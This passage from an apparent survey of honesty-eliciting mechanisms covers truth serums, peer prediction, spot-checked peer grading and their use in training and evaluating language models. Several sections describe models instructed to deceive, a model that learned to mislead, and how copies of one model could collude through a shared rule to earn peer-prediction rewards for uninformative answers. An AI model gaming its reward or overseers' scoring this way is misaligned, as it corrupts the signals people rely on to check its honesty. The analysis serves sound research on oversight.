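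It is also unclear why the training worked. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, with enough responses, an honest answer scores higher on average than a sycophantic one, and that the whole difference comes from the information score. But when they trained on the information score alone, the model gave the same answer to nearly everything, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. The prediction score doesn't depend on the answer, yet training on it alone reduced the share of changed answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full serum. They offer two possible explanations but don't test either one.

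The robust serum did not significantly reduce sycophancy, despite its stronger guarantee for small groups. With its basic version, changed answers rose by 11 points. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that training needs higher rewards for rarer answers, which the robust version lacks. But they note that the robust version scores each response against only two others instead of all 64, and the extra noise could explain the failure.

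Honesty here means giving the answer best supported by the model's own knowledge. All 64 responses come from one model, so they share its misconceptions. Mytsyk and colleagues say that the same reward would preserve the errors of a model with wrong beliefs.

### From present beliefs to future events

The same limit applies to forecasts. At best, the serum elicits what people believe now. Suppose a large panel is asked whether the chance that colds will fall by half by 2040 is below 10%. If 80% say "yes" and the panel predicted that 70% would, each "yes" earns an information score of ln(0.8/0.7) = 0.134. It earns this whether or not colds fall by half, because the formula doesn't include the outcome. If the whole panel relied on the same mistaken source, its honest answers would score as well as accurate ones.

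The assumption that everyone has the same kind of evidence is also less likely to hold for forecasts. Two people who dislike a film have much the same evidence, but two forecasters may both say 7% for unrelated reasons, and a third may know something that nobody else does. Suppose a forecaster has found a promising trial that the others missed, and believes that the chance is 25%. She expects only 2% of the panel to answer "20% or more", and expects the panel to have predicted that 5% would. Her honest answer would earn ln(0.02/0.05) = −0.92, while any answer exactly as common as predicted would earn zero, so she would have an incentive to hide the information that the sponsor most needs.

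The serum also needs a fixed list of answers, so the sponsor has to divide probabilities into ranges, and narrow ranges require a very large panel. The robust version works with only one yes/no question at a time, such as whether the chance is above 10%.

To score a probability forecast of an event, the sponsor must also use the event's outcome for at least some questions. It can ask each forecaster for a probability r and add the audit-lottery payment (z/ε) · S(r, y) to the serum score. If every question has some chance of being checked, this payment alone rewards honesty and doesn't require a common prior or honest peers. The serum then adds only a payment that arrives long before 2040. If the serum gives some forecasters a reason to misreport, the sponsor has to give the checked score more weight.

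For a question that nobody can ever check, the sponsor needs a substitute for the outcome, such as the report of a better-informed forecaster, or evidence that the panel's sincere beliefs are usually accurate. It could get that evidence by asking the same panel similar questions that resolve soon. If events that the panel considered 7% likely happened 15% of the time, the sponsor could raise the forecast for colds accordingly, assuming the panel errs in the same way about 2040 as about next year.

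## Peer prediction: from product ratings to language models

When nobody can check the answer to a question, a scorer can use another participant's report in its place. The Bayesian truth serum does this with a whole group's answers and predictions. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed a simpler method, peer prediction, which asks each person for one report and compares it with one other person's. They mainly had product reviews and grant panels in mind, but also mentioned outcomes that come too late to motivate anyone now.

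Each rater reports only what they observed, such as a good or bad experience with a product. The sponsor then takes three steps:

1. Choose another rater of the same product as the reference.
2. Use Bayes' rule to turn the first rater's report into a probability that the reference rater will report a good experience.
3. Score this probability against the reference rater's actual report, using a strictly proper scoring rule.

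Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers have a favourable experience with a good product 80% of the time and with a bad one 30% of the time. If Ann has a favourable experience, the probability that the product is good rises from 0.5 to 0.727, so the probability that Bob will also like it is 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664. If Ann has an unfavourable experience, the probability that Bob will like it is 0.411.

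Ann's report therefore selects one of two forecasts of Bob's report, 0.664 or 0.411. If Bob is honest and the sponsor uses the Brier reward, she expects

1 − 0.664 × 0.336 = 0.777 for an honest report, and

0.777 − (0.664 − 0.411)² = 0.713 for a lie.

After an unfavourable experience, Ann earns 0.758 if she reports honestly and 0.694 if she lies. She does better by being honest in both cases because her honest report selects the forecast she would make herself. The argument works whenever different experiences imply different probabilities for the other person's report, which is almost always true.

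Paying people simply to agree would not work. In an example by Miller and colleagues, good products please 85% of buyers and bad ones please 45%. A buyer with a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will be pleased, so if the sponsor paid for agreement, reporting a good experience would be more likely to earn the payment. Peer prediction avoids this because the sponsor's forecasts already account for how common good reports are.

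The sponsor has to know all three probabilities in the example, and Ann has to agree with them. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings and letting raters who disagree state their own beliefs before they see the product. A harder problem arises when a rater knows something about the reference rater. An economist on a grant panel may be able to guess what the computer scientists will say, which gives her a reason to report that guess instead of her own view.

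### When everyone gives the same answer

Ann's 0.777 depends on Bob's honesty. If all buyers report "favourable" whatever their experience, each forecast is 0.664 and is scored against a favourable report, so each buyer earns 1 − (0.664 − 1)² = 0.887. A buyer who is the only one to report "unfavourable" earns 0.653. Nobody gains by changing alone, so this is an uninformative equilibrium, and it pays everyone more than honesty does. Always reporting "unfavourable" is another, and it pays 0.831, compared with an average of 0.768 when everyone is honest.

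Miller and colleagues suggest subtracting another rater's payment from each rater's, so that the payments always add up to zero. The group as a whole then can't profit from colluding. But everyone averages zero whether they are all honest or all say "favourable", so the group has no reason to prefer honesty.

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested which equilibrium people choose. They recruited online workers to play a Halloween game. In each round, the computer chose one of two houses at random. One house gave out M&M's with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.7, and both otherwise gave out gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet from the chosen house and then claimed to have one kind or the other. Bonuses depended on everyone's claims. Players could not talk, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. 1,988 people played 861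 games, most of them 20 rounds long.

The researchers tried four versions of peer prediction. When each player's report is compared with only one other report, at least one uninformative equilibrium always pays players more than honest reporting does. Two of the versions therefore used groups of four and compared each player's report with those of the other three.

| Version | Bonus if all are honest | Bonus if all make the same claim | Games that settled on fixed claims | Games that settled on honesty |
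|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| Three players, equal pay | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Four players, identical claims not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5% | none |
| Four players, identical claims pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

In the second version, players had no financial reason to prefer one sweet, but gummy bears were slightly more common, and that small difference was enough for players to coordinate. The four-player versions stopped most groups from coordinating but did not make the players honest. Many seemed to choose more or less at random.

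In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat 90 cents, and two thirds of them were honest in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategic behaviour. The instructions told players that they could claim either kind, which probably made lying more acceptable than in a real review. The game also favoured flat pay, because looking at a sweet takes no effort. Flat pay gives people no reason to work on a difficult question, so the experiment doesn't show that flat pay would produce better forecasts.

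### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

A sponsor who asks many similar questions can remove the reward for uninformative answers. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) pay two raters for agreeing on the same question and subtract the rate at which they would agree by chance. The sponsor estimates that rate by comparing one rater's answers with the other's answers to different questions. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes this as the first multi-question mechanism.

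The table applies the idea to the product example, with a payment of 1 for agreement on the same product and a deduction of 1 for agreement across different products.

| What both raters do | Agreement on the same product | Agreement across products | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 63% | 50.5% | 0.125 |
| Always say "favourable" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
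| Report the opposite of what they saw | 63% | 50.5% | 0.125 |
| Say "favourable" if the product's name is in the first half of the alphabet | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Always saying "favourable" is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer profitable. The sponsor also doesn't need to know the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, only that buyers of the same product tend to have similar experiences. If all buyers report the opposite of their experience, they earn as much as they would by being honest. But they would have to coordinate in a strange way, and the sponsor could recover the evidence by reversing every answer.

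The last row shows a more serious problem. If both raters follow the alphabet, they earn four times as much as honest raters and reveal nothing about the products. The proofs exclude this strategy by assuming that a rater's answer depends only on the rater's own evidence about the product, but raters can also see the name, the picture and the wording of the question. Honesty is still an equilibrium, because a rater who follows the alphabet while the other is honest earns zero on average, but it is not the equilibrium that pays the most.

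With more than two possible answers, rewarding only exact matches can be a mistake, because a product that one buyer gives five stars is quite likely to get four from another. The Correlated Agreement mechanism from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder et al., 2016) therefore rewards every pair of answers that occurs together on the same question more often than it would by chance. No equilibrium earns a higher reward than honesty, and honesty earns strictly more than answering without looking at the evidence. The sponsor has to know which pairs of answers are positively correlated, but can learn this approximately from the reports on a large set of questions.

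Honesty may still tie with other strategies. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the mechanism makes honesty strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations with another rater's answers. If four and five stars have the same pattern, a rater who reports five stars for both can expect to score as well as an honest one.

All of these methods need a batch of similar questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh think this requirement is reasonable for jobs such as identifying adult content. It might also be reasonable for SCORE's 3,000 claims, but a one-off question about colds in 2040 has no natural batch.

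*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang et al., 2026) uses a multi-question method to choose sources for a language model. The system splits a draft summary into claims, records each source's position on every claim, and scores the sources on how informatively they agree. It then removes unreliable sources and rewrites the summary. In the paper's experiments, this made the summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate.

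### Scoring free-text answers with a third model

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models that write out their reasoning. Long answers almost never match word for word, so the researchers use another model, the "expert", to judge how much one answer helps predict another.

To score Alice's answer against Bob's, they show the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question and Alice's answer to it. They then measure the probability that the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer, and repeat the measurement without showing any of Alice's answers. Alice's score is

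ln P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − ln P(Bob's answer).

Alice earns ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if seeing her answer doubles the probability of Bob's, and loses 0.69 if it halves it. Each participant takes both roles with every other participant, and the method adds up the scores over all pairings and experts. The method can also reward experts for accurate predictions, but the experiments did not do this.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all participants and experts share a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. The proof uses the fact that, when everyone is honest, Alice's average score measures how much information her answer contains about the others' answers. Distorting an answer or leaving something out can't increase that information. If everyone gives the same fixed answer, the expert can predict it without help, so everyone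 scores zero.

Models with different training may not share a prior, so a further theorem relaxes this assumption. Priors may vary if participants and experts come from the same population, their disagreements are limited, and there are enough of them. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that with probability 1 − δ nobody can gain more than ε by lying. The theorem requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

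(16(I + L)/ε) × ln((I + L)/ε + A/δ),

where A is the number of possible answers, I limits how strongly one participant's answer can indicate another's, and L limits how far two priors can disagree. For a four-option question with I = L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it gives about 1.6 million. Smaller groups may also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem provides no guarantee for the groups of four participants and one expert in the main experiments.

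The score also has a symmetry that limits what it can show about two participants. By Bayes' rule, Alice's score equals

ln [P(both answers) / (P(Alice's answer) × P(Bob's answer))],

which stays the same if Alice and Bob swap places. With an expert that reasons perfectly, an honest participant and a liar would therefore get identical scores from each other. Each would still have a reason to be honest if the other was, but the sponsor could not use the scores to identify the liar. If the method does identify the liar in a pair, it can do so only because real experts reason imperfectly.

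This is at odds with the intuition that Qiu and colleagues give in a talk about the method. They ask how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, although 3 seems obvious. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say 3, but someone who believes the answer is 3 would not expect anyone to say 4. This asymmetry exists when participants predict each other's answers directly, but it disappears from the formula above when a perfect expert makes the predictions for them.

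### Results from 85 domains

The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy, and used the correct answers only to check the results. The models all date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than the best current ones.

Larger models generally earned higher scores. The participants were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the expert was a Mistral model with 7 billion. When the researchers averaged results by domain, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.50 overall and about 0.8 in mathematics and biology. It was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. None of the questions were forecasts, and forecasting a social trend may have more in common with the humanities and general knowledge than with mathematics.

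The choice of expert matters a great deal. The table gives the correlation between each answer's score and whether the answer was correct, both for peer prediction and for asking a model of the same size to grade each answer from 1 to 10.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
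| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The participating models in this test had 500 million to 8 billion parameters. Peer prediction worked better with small experts, and with the largest one it scored correct answers lower than wrong ones. A sponsor with a trustworthy 7-billion-parameter model would have done better to use it as the grader. Peer prediction is useful when every available judge is much weaker than the models under test.

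The tests of deception support the same conclusion. Qiu and colleagues told some participants to give false but convincing answers and measured how well the scores separated these from honest answers. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. The researchers' explanation is that a weak expert relies on Alice's answer, so an honest one helps it a lot and a misleading one does a lot of damage, whereas a strong expert can work out the answer itself.

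This pattern is not reliable enough to use as a rule for choosing an expert. In a further test, the participants were one honest and one deceptive version of the same model. With a 360-million-parameter expert and 3-billion-parameter participants, the honest version scored higher on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and 7-billion-parameter participants, it scored higher on only 44%, which is below chance. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and participants about a fifth of its size, the figure was 81%. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some checked questions.

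A model told to lie may do so unusually clumsily, so the researchers also tested MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training on human approval. Smaller experts were again better at distinguishing its answers from honest ones.

The training experiment used the scores as a reward. The researchers first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, about one-sixtieth of the Llama model's size. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct grades, even when the grades came from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

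The result is encouraging, but the experiment was easier than real use in two ways. Only one of the four copies of Llama was instructed to deceive, so most answers were honest. The researchers also computed the scores before training began, so the model had little opportunity to learn answers that score well without being true. It might learn them if it kept producing new answers and receiving new scores.

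### Copies of one model

Peer prediction assumes that participants have separate evidence, but language models learn from much of the same text. Copies of one model differ only in their random sampling and in what each one looks up.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so errors may not become less correlated as AI improves.

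Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether agreement among models is a sign of truth. Five open models answered 335 yes/no questions 25 times each at two settings of randomness. No way of combining their answers was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On 100 questions about future events, no method did better than chance. The best forecasting systems are now far better than that, but the finding about copies of the same model is still relevant. Switching to the higher randomness setting changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. The models were also much better at predicting how other models would vote than at recognising which answers were right. Peer prediction rewards models for predicting each other's answers, in the hope that this will lead them to give correct ones.

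Shared evidence inflates the payments. In the product example, two copies that always had the same experience would earn 0.495 per question under the multi-question method. That is about four times as much as two independent buyers would earn, although each copy's evidence is no better. Two copies that share a misconception about colds would also earn more than two forecasters who had studied the question separately and reached slightly different conclusions.

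The opposite problem, which the truth serum shares, is that forecasters have no incentive to reveal evidence that only they hold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reward such evidence, because it does not help anyone predict the other answers. Training on peer prediction scores could therefore teach copies of a model to rely on what they have in common and leave out what only one of them has found.

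Copies could also collude more easily than people. The players in the Halloween game had to watch each other's claims for several rounds before they settled on a sweet. A strategic copy can work out what it would do and expect the other copies to do the same, so it may not need to communicate or practice.

A test with meaningless questions suggests how this might work. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Although there was no right answer, some pairs of different models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If all four letters were equally common, the multi-question method would pay a pair that scored 0.35 about 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.26 per question, roughly twice what the honest buyers earn. These models were not trying to coordinate, and models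 that tried could presumably do much better by using the alphabet or any other feature of the question.

The method of Qiu and colleagues is open to the same trick if the expert is weak. Suppose two copies, Alice and Bob, choose "yes" or "no" by a rule based on the wording of the question. An expert that understood the rule could predict Bob's answer without seeing Alice's, so neither copy would earn anything. An expert too weak to work out the rule could still notice that the answers always match. It would give Bob's answer a probability of 0.5 before seeing Alice's and nearly 1 afterward, and each copy would earn about 0.69 for an uninformative answer. A weak expert may therefore be good at exposing ordinary lies but vulnerable to a rule that only the participants can work out. Nobody appears to have tested this.

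Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when deceptive copies are numerous. They used four copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and told one, two or three of them to deceive. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the expert, the honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher even when two copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The researchers also compared each copy's score with what it would have scored by changing its own answer while the others kept theirs. With the small expert, honesty scored higher on average in every group, including the one with three deceptive copies.

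These deceptive copies wrote their false answers separately and were not told to raise their scores, so the test provides little evidence about deliberate collusion. The researchers also ran a test with three different model families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, to check that the method doesn't merely reward answers that resemble the majority's. Small experts again did better than large ones. This is good evidence that the method can detect more than similarity to the majority, at least when the deceptive participants don't coordinate.

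Qiu and colleagues propose a large and varied group of participants, possibly including people, as a remedy for both collusion and privately held evidence. They describe such measures as "more like heuristics than robust solutions". Variety is also harder to achieve if models from different companies make the same mistakes.

Miller and colleagues suggested choosing each reference rater at random after the reports are in, which makes it hard for two particular raters to conspire. This does not help against copies, because any reference the sponsor draws will be another copy. Miller and colleagues also suggested looking for suspicious patterns in the ratings and hiring an outside expert to evaluate the products with those patterns independently. But copies that share a mistake may produce no suspicious pattern, so the sponsor would have to send the expert some questions chosen at random.

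## Peer grading: when a random check alone does better

A sponsor who can check only some answers must decide what to pay for the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that it is often better to pay a fixed amount for every unchecked answer than to use peer prediction, even though peer prediction uses reports the sponsor already has. Their main example is a class in which students grade one another's essays and a teaching assistant (TA) can regrade a few of them.

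### Reading an essay or glancing at it

In Gao and colleagues' model, a student can either read an essay carefully or glance at it. Careful reading takes effort and gives useful but imperfect evidence of the essay's quality. A glance takes no effort and shows features such as length and formatting. For simplicity, they assume that these features are unrelated to quality and look the same to every student.

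In the previous section, raters who followed the alphabet earned four times as much as honest ones under a multi-question method. Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method that uses only the participants' reports and doesn't require the sponsor to know how the evidence is distributed.

The proof compares two kinds of evidence, A and B. Suppose a method can get students to report either kind honestly, and it pays at least as much for A as for B. Now imagine a class in which careful reading produces evidence with the statistical pattern of B, while formatting has the pattern of A. If all the students grade by formatting, they earn the payment for A and do no work. If they all read the essays, they do more work for the payment for B, which is no higher. The sponsor can't correct for this, because the reports would look the same in a class where A came from careful reading.

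Honest effort may still earn the highest reward in a particular class if careful readers agree closely enough, but the sponsor can't guarantee this from the reports alone.

De Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, doubt that students would coordinate in this way. They argue that students whose essays got low grades under an arbitrary rule would object to it, and they note that nobody had seen such a scheme in CrowdGrader, their grading system. This is a good argument against a rule based on the alphabet, but students can judge essays by appearance without agreeing to do so. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, suggest that students who each combine several superficial features could arrive at similar grades. The argument about low grades also doesn't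 apply to AI forecasters, because they have no essays of their own being graded.

### Two ways to pay for unchecked work

Gao and colleagues compare two designs. In both, the TA regrades each essay with probability p and pays the student according to how well the two grades match. When there is no TA grade, the hybrid design pays by peer prediction, and the constant design pays a fixed amount whatever the student reported.

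Under the constant design, reading an essay affects a student's pay only if the TA checks it. Let Y_read be the expected payment for an honest report on a checked essay, Y_glance the most a student can expect without reading it, and c the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile if

p × (Y_read − Y_glance) > c,

so the minimum check probability is c / (Y_read − Y_glance). Other students' reports don't appear in the formula, so above this threshold honest effort is a dominant strategy.

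For example, suppose half the essays are good and half are bad, and a student earns 10 points for matching the TA's grade. A careful reader matches the TA 80% of the time and someone who guesses matches 50% of the time, so reading raises the expected score on a checked essay by 3 points, from 5 to 8. If a student would give up 0.6 points to avoid reading an essay, the TA must check 0.6/3 = 20% of the essays.

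Suppose the sponsor uses the hybrid design with the multi-question method, again with 10 points at stake. Careful readers also agree with each other 80% of the time, and half the essays look well formatted, regardless of their quality.

| Points per essay | Everyone reads | Everyone grades by formatting |
|---|---|---|
| If the TA checks | 8 | 5 |
| If the TA doesn't check | 10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 3 | 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 |
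| Cost of reading | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average at p = 20% | 3.4 | 5 |
| Average at p = 52% | 5 | 5 |

The TA now has to check at least 52% of the essays to make honest effort as rewarding as grading by formatting. The TA would have to check 70% to stop grading by formatting from being an equilibrium.

The general theorem covers any hybrid in which grading by the free evidence would be an equilibrium, and would pay everyone at least as much as honesty, if reading cost nothing and the TA never checked. For such a hybrid, the check probability that makes honesty the best-paying equilibrium is never lower than the one that makes it a dominant strategy under the constant design. If Z_read and Z_glance are the peer prediction payments when everyone reads and when everyone glances, honesty pays at least as well in the hybrid only if

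p × (Y_read − Y_glance) − (1 − p) × (Z_glance − Z_read) ≥ c.

The second term never increases the left side, so p must be at least as high as under the constant design. A similar argument applies to the other route, in which checks eliminate the bad equilibrium.

Gao and colleagues show that the theorem applies to three groups of methods, assuming that the free evidence is equally likely to suggest each grade:

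- **Agreement on one item.** This group includes simple payment for agreement and the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for agreeing on a rare answer.
- **Agreement across many items.** This group includes Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, Correlated Agreement, and methods by Kamble and colleagues and by Radanovic and Faltings.
- **Answers plus predictions.** This group includes Witkowski and Parkes's robust truth serum, two related methods by Radanovic and Faltings, and one by Riley. The result for this group also requires a scoring rule that treats all answers alike, as the Brier and logarithmic scores do.

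The theorem does not cover Miller and colleagues' original peer prediction, which requires the sponsor to know the distribution of evidence, or Prelec's truth serum, whose guarantee holds only for a very large group.

The hybrid can need more checks than random checking alone because peer prediction rewards students for doing what the group does. If the group is grading by formatting, the checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of reading. The result is surprising because the hybrid uses more information and is designed to give a weaker guarantee, so one would expect it to need fewer checks.

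The hybrid would be the better design if the sponsor only needed honesty to be one equilibrium among several. In the example, it achieves this with no checks. When everyone else reads, a student who also reads earns 2.4 points after subtracting the effort of reading, compared with 0 for a student who grades by formatting. The constant design gives students no reason to read if the check probability is below 20%. The constant design is therefore better for a sponsor who fears coordination, but not for one who is confident that most participants will do the work.

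### The cost of effort and other limits

Under the audit lottery, any positive check probability is enough to make a forecaster report its belief honestly, but getting it to do research first requires a minimum probability. Suppose $8 of research raises a forecaster's expected Brier reward from 0.75 to 0.80, and the sponsor pays $1,600 times the Brier reward on checked questions. The research then earns the forecaster an expected $80 more if the question is checked, so the sponsor must check at least 10% of questions to cover the $8. Dividing the reward by the check probability would allow fewer checks, but Gao and colleagues treat the reward's size as fixed, since a teacher can't make one essay review worth more than the whole course grade.

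No check probability is high enough if the effort outweighs what a student gains from it on a checked item. In the grading example, this happens when a student would give up more than 3 points to avoid reading. The theorem also assumes that students are risk-neutral. A cautious student may decide that an uncertain gain isn't worth the certain effort of reading, so the TA would have to check more often.

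Every item must also have some chance of being checked. If students know that the TA can't grade a certain essay, the constant design gives them the same reward whatever grade they report. Peer prediction gives them some reason to read it if they expect others to. The same is true of forecasts that nobody will ever be able to check. The TA's grades can be noisy but must be unbiased, or students will learn to predict the TA's mistakes.

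A sponsor can sometimes check less often by making the probability of a check depend on the report. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) studies a design with two grades, in which students earn a fixed reward if the TA checks and agrees with their grade, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that half of the essays are good, that students and TAs each like a good essay 80% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, and that students value the effort of reading an essay at 2% of the reward. With the same check probability for all reports, the TA must check 25% of them to make reading and honest grading worthwhile. If the probability can depend on the report, checking 14.4% of "good" reports and 17.6% of "bad" ones is enough.

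This works because "good" is the more common grade, so it is the better guess for someone who hasn't read the essay. Checking "bad" reports more often raises their chance of earning the reward, which removes the advantage of guessing "good". Letting a report affect its chance of being checked can distort reporting, as described earlier, but here the designer chooses the probabilities so that honest reporting still earns the most.

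### Evidence from classrooms

*Mechanical TA* (Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown, 2015) describes three years of a computing course with about 70 students, who wrote short essays almost every week. Each student reviewed three essays by others. At first, TAs marked all of a student's reviews. Students who reviewed well enough became "independent" and automatically received 100% for each later review unless a TA checked it. This arrangement is close to the constant design.

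Every essay had some chance of a random check, but TAs also checked every essay that received a grade of 80% or more, so that students couldn't avoid work by giving high grades. A TA who found a poor review could also mark the same student's earlier reviews, which increased the penalty for being caught. Students could also appeal their grades.

In 2013, every student became independent by the end of the course, and all but one of those promoted stayed independent. Independent students wrote clearly better reviews than supervised ones, but they had become independent because they reviewed well, so this doesn't show that the threat of a check kept them honest. Exam marks were higher than in the two previous years, but the course had also introduced practice reviews and a more detailed marking guide. The study shows the design is workable in a real class, but it didn't include a comparison group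 that had no checks or one that used peer prediction.

CrowdGrader provides evidence about combining instructor checks with peer comparison. De Alfaro and colleagues first saw the problem in a class of 83 students, where the share giving the maximum grade to every essay they reviewed rose to 60% by the thirteenth assignment. Honest reviewers were losing marks for disagreeing with the others. The remedy was to have instructors grade some essays and to penalise students for the squared difference between their grade and the instructor's. If an essay had no instructor's grade, students were compared with the other students' average instead.

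Before this change, 24.3% of students across all classes with at least 50 students gave only maximum grades. On the 31 later assignments where instructors or TAs used the new option, 11.3% did. De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that unjustified top grades "effectively ceased", but this seems too strong, because only 73.3% of the top grades that instructors checked were within 10% of the instructor's own grade. Instructors also chose whether to use the option, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

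A calculation by De Alfaro and colleagues illustrates the disadvantage of a hybrid. Suppose everyone gives an essay a grade that is one point wrong, and the effort of reviewing it is equivalent to a quarter of the penalty for a one-point error. A student who reads the essay should move only part of the way towards the correct grade, because the other students' average still counts if the instructor doesn't check. The benefit of reading is then proportional to p², so reading is worthwhile only if the instructor checks with a probability of at least √0.25 = 50%. With a constant reward for unchecked reviews, the benefit would be proportional to p, and 25% would be enough.

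### Checking in layers

With any fixed check probability, the instructor's work grows with the class. De Alfaro and colleagues propose a hierarchy that avoids this. The instructor and each of a few students grade one essay in common. Each of those students does the same with several others, and so on down the levels. A student's score depends on how closely their grade on the shared essay matches the grade from the level above. Students don't know which essay is shared with that level. If everyone has five students directly below them, an instructor who grades five essays can supervise 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 students in four levels.

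Students at the first level do best to grade honestly because the instructor grades honestly. Students at the second level expect this and do best to be honest too, and the same reasoning applies at each level below. Honesty is therefore the only equilibrium. If reading takes effort, the penalty for a wrong grade on the shared essay must also exceed five times the effort of reading one essay, since only one essay in five counts.

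The chain of reasoning requires students to trust everyone above them, so honesty isn't a dominant strategy. Goel and Faltings (2018) add in *Deep Bayesian Trust* that the hierarchy is unfair because students near the top get more accurate evaluations than those further down.

Their alternative estimates each worker's accuracy and corrects for the errors of the person used for comparison. Suppose Ann answered some yes/no questions with known answers and was right 90% of the time. Bob agrees with her on 74% of a different set. If his accuracy is a, and their errors are independent and equally likely whether the right answer is yes or no, then 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.74, so a = 0.8. The sponsor pays Bob for his estimated accuracy of 80% and can then use his answers to evaluate others. In simulations, testing only five workers on 30 questions with known answers was enough to start a chain that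 evaluated hundreds more workers.

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this scheme if each worker treats all questions in a batch alike. But the scheme also assumes that workers' errors are independent, which is a problem for language models. If two copies of a model are each right 80% of the time and always agree, estimating the second copy's accuracy from their agreement rate under this assumption gives 133%.

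### Replies in defence of peer prediction

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the 2016 result depends on three restrictive assumptions. First, Gao and colleagues add up separate payments for each item, although a sponsor could instead pay participants according to how their total scores rank. Second, they fix the size of the rewards, although larger rewards would allow fewer checks. Third, they assume that everyone who makes no effort sees exactly the same thing.

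The second objection shows that the thresholds are not fixed, but the constant design's threshold is still lower than the hybrid's. If the reward for matching the TA in the grading example rises from 10 points to 100 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 20% to 2% under the constant design and from 52% to about 8% under the hybrid.

Xu and colleagues compare methods under other assumptions by calculating what share of tasks a sponsor would have to check to motivate workers as cheaply as peer prediction does. They simulated 50 workers labelling 500 items, with five workers per item and pay based on rank. At moderately high effort, simple payment for agreement did better than checking 60% of the items, and Correlated Agreement did slightly worse than checking 50%. Peer prediction did much worse when most workers made little effort, because their reports were too noisy to score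 others against.

These figures show that peer prediction can be valuable when most participants work honestly. They don't show that it can resist coordination, because the simulated workers always reported what they saw, and those who made no effort saw independent random noise instead of a shared feature like formatting. Payment by rank can also encourage gambling, as in the election example. Xu and colleagues accept that evidence that takes little effort to gather may still be a strong objection. For example, people who rate chatbot answers can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true.

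They point to a method by Kong and Schoenebeck that tries to use this difference to the sponsor's advantage. It assumes that someone who has studied an item carefully can also predict what a careless person would say about it, but that a careless person can't predict the careful answer. Careful participants then earn extra for predicting the careless answers. The assumption is plausible for the question about colds, since a forecaster who had researched it could probably guess what a quick search would suggest. But an AI could learn to predict what careless forecasters will say, and so earn the bonus, without researching the question.

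## Scoring against a better-informed forecaster

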